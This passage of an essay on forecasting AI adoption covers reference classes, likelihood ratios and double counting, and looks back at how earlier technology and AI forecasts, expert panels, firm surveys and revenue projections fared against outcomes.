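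| Revisions | The first published figure counts |
| No suitable survey | The question is void |

When each firm counts once, small insurance agencies and financial advisers make up most of the total. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts AI use at around 37% of businesses with at least 250 employees in the six months to May 2026. A question about large firms alone would therefore need a much higher starting probability.

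Generative AI assisted with 9.7% of working hours in finance and insurance in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 6.3% nationally, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026). The sector's figure was up from 7.0% a year earlier but down from 11.0% the previous quarter, so the series is noisy. It also doesn't separate agents from chatbots.

### Three starting points

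The first reference class is promising technologies outside AI, with a base rate of about 8% for rapid deployment within five years. Of the three technologies that met that standard, the personal computer and the internet did so within three years, and the gas turbine took all five. Reducing 8% by a third gives a starting point of about 5% for deployment within three years.

The second reference class is nine celebrated AI results. Translation, code generation and probably protein structure prediction reached wide use within three years. Adding three forgotten results that did not reach wide use in that time lowers the rate from 3 out of 9 to 3 out of 12, or 25%.

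The third class, recent AI products for work, moved fastest. Generative AI reached 28% of American workers in under two years, and coding agents reached over a fifth of GitHub projects in about one. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a summary of an annual industry report, cites figures from the financial technology firm Ramp that put the share of American companies paying for AI tools at 5% in 2023 and 44% in 2025. But the Census Bureau's survey matches the question most closely, because it counts all kinds of firms equally. It found that 17.3% used any AI in any function three years after ChatGPT's launch, just short of the threshold. Because the measures disagree, 50% is a reasonable starting point for this class, though it is a judgement rather than a count.

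### Updating without counting twice

The new model has two features that favour rapid deployment. It is built into office software that firms already pay for, and firms can start with tasks where mistakes are easy to fix, such as collecting documents for an insurance renewal. Each feature has an illustrative likelihood ratio of 3, so a forecaster might multiply the odds of rapid deployment by 9.

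Multiplying the two features' separate ratios of 3 to get 9 would be a mistake, because the features tend to occur together. In the six AI cases, the fast ones mostly had both and the slow ones had neither. Suppose, for illustration, that both features are present before 60% of rapid deployments and 15% of the others. Together they have a ratio of 4. Once the forecaster knows about the distribution, the low cost of error adds a ratio of only 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33. Multiplying by 9 would be right only if, within each group, each feature were equally common whether or not the other was present.

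A reference class can also already include the evidence. Every case in the second class began with a celebrated result, so a forecaster using that class learns nothing new from the jump. The products in the third class also mostly followed large improvements, reached users through existing software or websites, and began with low-stakes work. Their success rate already reflects all three advantages.

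| Reference class | Start | Jump | Distribution | Low cost of error | Result | If every ratio applied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies outside AI | 5% | 1.5 | 3 | 1.33 | 24% | 42% |
| Celebrated AI results | 25% | 1 | 3 | 1.33 | 57% | 82% |
| Recent AI products for work | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 93% |

All the ratios are illustrative. The last column multiplies the odds for every class by 1.5 × 3 × 3, or 13.5. For recent AI products, this double counting turns an even chance into near certainty.

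The choice of reference class changes the forecast by 33 percentage points, from 24% to 57%. The jump makes a difference only in the first class, where it raises the forecast by about two points, from 5% to 7%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore focus on choosing and counting comparable cases rather than on measuring the jump precisely.

The forecast also depends on how the forecaster codes each feature. An agent that sends a payment to the wrong account does serious harm, and if firms think most of their work carries that kind of risk, the second feature, that errors do little harm, is missing. On the same illustrative figures, it is missing in 20% of rapid deployments with ready distribution and 40% of other cases with ready distribution, so its absence halves the odds of rapid deployment. The three results fall to 11%, 33% and 33%.

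Weighting the three reference classes equally gives a forecast of 44% if firms can start with low-stakes tasks and 26% if they can't. A forecaster who is 75% sure that firms can start this way should answer about 40%. Because reasonable people could defend anything from about 25% to 55%, the published forecast should include the reference classes and ratios, so that readers can replace any they reject.

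### How older technology forecasts turned out

The worked forecast relies on judgement, and the record of such judgement is mixed. In 1967 the researchers Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) describes a later review that found fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, so the rest must have done considerably worse.

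For *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and Muehlhauser counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was good enough. About 45% passed. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to happen, which would make them hugely overconfident. He supports this reading by pointing out that they gave roughly even odds to a second list of "less likely" innovations. He also notes that many of the forecasts were too vague to judge easily.

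The best-rated forecasts included "Pervasive business use of computers", which is about deployment, and the worst included human hibernation, which never became possible. The 45% therefore mixes failures of invention with failures of adoption. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, gives automated grocery and department stores as an example of failed adoption, since they were technically feasible but people didn't want them. He finds that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living, and too little only in electronics.

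*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and expertise made little difference to accuracy. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. This supports the idea that deployment is harder to forecast than capability, but a higher error rate doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

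The marketing scholar Steven Schnaars argued in his 1989 book *Megamistakes* that forecasters tend to fall in love with a technology and forget to ask whether customers would want it at the price. Like Kay, he found forecasters too optimistic about use. Both looked back at forecasts that had become famous, which may have been bolder than average.

### A prediction nobody can score

Sayash Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* predicted that adoption would be "far slower" than claims of an economic revolution implied, although specific sectors would change rapidly. Many people would call that forecast correct. Kapoor illustrated the obstacles to adoption with a seemingly simple tool, software that transcribes doctors' conversations with patients. It sometimes invents content, and hospitals also have to fit it into their routines and comply with privacy rules.

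His reasons were sound, but he didn't give a number or name a measure. A prediction that fewer than 15% of American firms would use AI to produce goods or services by the end of 2025 would almost certainly have been correct, since the figure was about 10% in September. But a prediction that Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be no more than triple its 2024 total would have been wrong, since the company's published accounts show a roughly twelvefold rise. His actual prediction is compatible with both outcomes, and with the flat surveys of late 2025 as well as the growth that followed, so it can't be used to judge anyone's skill.

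### What the expert panel predicted

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 339 experts from AI research, economics, industry and policy. The institute, a non-profit, asks questions that will have definite answers. It also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. For uncertain quantities, each person gives the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below.

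The panel's main question about deployment is what share of American working hours generative AI will assist. The prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, which is based on this question, lists the median forecasts as 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. It also quotes the resolution rule, which uses a future edition of the St. Louis Fed's survey or, if necessary, a similar study that an expert panel selects.

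The first forecast date has passed, and the median expert's forecast of 4% was too low. AI assisted with 5.7% of work hours by August 2025, according to AI CERTs, a secondary source that cites the Fed researchers. The FRED Blog figure for the second quarter of 2026 is 6.3%, so the value at the end of 2025 was probably about 6%.

But the institute had shown the experts the wrong baseline, 2%, from an early draft of the Fed study. A later draft gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. The experts forecast that the share would double, but it rose by less than half. They underestimated the level of use and overestimated its growth, so whether they were too pessimistic or too optimistic depends on which is scored.

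The later forecasts look reasonable so far. Since late 2024, the share has grown by roughly 1.3 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach about 8% at the end of 2027, as the panel expected, and 12% at the end of 2030. If it instead keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach about 9% in 2027 and 19% in 2030, close to the panel's forecast of 18%.

For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a median of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more. When Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' full forecasts, the middle half of the distribution ran from 7% to 35%. About half of that spread came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. The superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

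The panel also answered questions about use that haven't resolved yet. The median expert expects that by 2030, driverless vehicles will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips and 15% of adults will use AI daily for companionship or emotional support, up from 6%. Even the middle half of the combined forecasts for driverless trips runs from 7% to 46%.

The panel's forecasts of capability have been clearly too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 round in which the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved three between them. GPT-5.2 still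 reached the level forecast for 2030 about five years early, but a difference of two problems looks smaller than it does in percentages.

Experts underestimated AI progress by more on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on its first three tiers by 2030. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of the fourth and hardest tier. The institute's earlier research had also found that forecasts underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

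### How well firms predict their own use

The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in six months, which creates a forecast and an outcome every two weeks. Highfill and Samuels compared the two for 2023–2026 in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*. At first, firms adopted AI more slowly than they expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate.

According to the study's figures, reported by TechInformed, firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were, though firms in finance and professional services underestimated their growth. Their underestimate is a small reason to raise the worked forecast above.

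The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* says that the predictions were within two percentage points on average. That is very accurate when a fifth of firms use AI, but at the start of 2024, when fewer than 5% did, an error of two points would have been more than two fifths of the total. The Census question also changed in November 2025, so expectations from before the change can't be fairly compared with outcomes from after it.

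Six months is a short time, and many of these firms were probably describing plans they had already made. Their accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate a three-year forecast would be.

### Revenue against the predictions

AI companies' revenue is the other measure of use with several recorded forecasts. Metaculus' *Total OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI annualized revenues 2025* (2024) shows a late estimate of $29.8 billion from 13 forecasters, and the actual total was about $30.5 billion. The companies had published most of the information by the time of that estimate, so its accuracy isn't evidence of foresight.

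*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the scenario's numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. But company revenue was ahead of the scenario, according to a comment on Second Thoughts by someone who apparently took part in the grading. The commenter explained that a published score of 80% was the average of revenue and company valuations, with valuations at 44%. If it was a simple average, revenue was growing at about 116% of the predicted pace.

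Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* erred the other way, at least for a while. He had sketched an AI revenue run rate of about $100 billion, and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* judged in 2026 that actual revenue was well behind that. Its spring figures were about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic. By September, if press reports about OpenAI are right, the two companies together had reached about $137 billion, which would reverse the verdict if the sketch is scored against their combined revenue.

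### Do experts overestimate use?

People often say that experts underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how much people will use it. The recent forecasts support the first claim more than the second, for which the usual example is Hinton's advice about radiologists.

| Forecast | Subject | Compared with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel: hard programming problems | Capability | Too low |
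| Expert panel: FrontierMath by 2030 | Capability | Too low, judging by the harder tier |
| Experts on three older benchmarks | Capability | Too low |
| *AI 2027*: numerical measures for 2025 | Mixed, including revenue | Too high |
| Expert panel: working hours in 2025 | Use | Level too low, growth too high |
| Firms' own plans, 2023 | Use | Too high |
| Firms' own plans, late 2025 | Use | About right |
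| *AI 2027*: revenue | Use | Too low |
| *Situational Awareness*: revenue | Use | Too high in spring 2026, doubtful by September |

The panel and earlier experts repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores, though *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. Forecasts of use have been too high in some cases and too low in others. A firm describing its plans also has different expertise from an AI researcher forecasting the economy.

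The record is too small to show whether experts tend to overestimate use. If forecasters had no bias, four or more of five independent forecasts would still be too high about 19% of the time. If experts really did overestimate use three times out of four, it would take around 30 independent forecasts to have a 90% chance of seeing a result that luck alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The table has five forecasts of use, and they aren't independent, because a surge in AI spending affects revenue, firms' plans and working hours together. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell how well calibrated anyone is.

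Larger collections of forecasts exist, but they aren't enough to answer the question. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is self-graded, and whether it is good depends on how unlikely the predictions were.

### Habits that the record supports

A forecaster shouldn't lower an estimate of use just because experts are thought to overestimate it. A specific reason for doubt, such as a slow approval process, belongs in the likelihood ratios, where others can examine it.

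Forecasters usually spend too little time checking the baseline. The panel's starting figure was half the later estimate, which affected the 2025 answer more than any opinion about AI did. A forecaster should find the latest edition of the data, note its margin of error, and record both the predicted level and the predicted growth.

Forecasters should give wide ranges, since Kahn and Wiener were apparently right roughly half as often as they expected. They should also revise those ranges often. In 2023, even firms couldn't predict their own AI use six months ahead, so a three-year forecast made in 2026 will need new evidence long before 2029.

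Choosing forecasters by seniority or by their general view of AI doesn't seem to help. Wise found little benefit from expertise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on one year's questions as those who expected it later.

It also helps to make the same forecast twice, once without knowing whether a jump will happen and once assuming that it does. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, an NBER study, does this for economic growth, using a scenario of rapid AI progress. If someone gives 30% without the assumption and 39% with it, the implied likelihood ratio is about 1.5. Someone who goes from 30% to 80% is using a ratio of more than 9, and should be able to explain why such jumps so rarely come before slow deployments.

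Finally, forecasters need to score their forecasts. A simple method is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. One result proves almost nothing, but a few dozen forecasts about the use of different AI abilities would show whether a forecaster's ratios are too large and give the next forecaster a better reference class.
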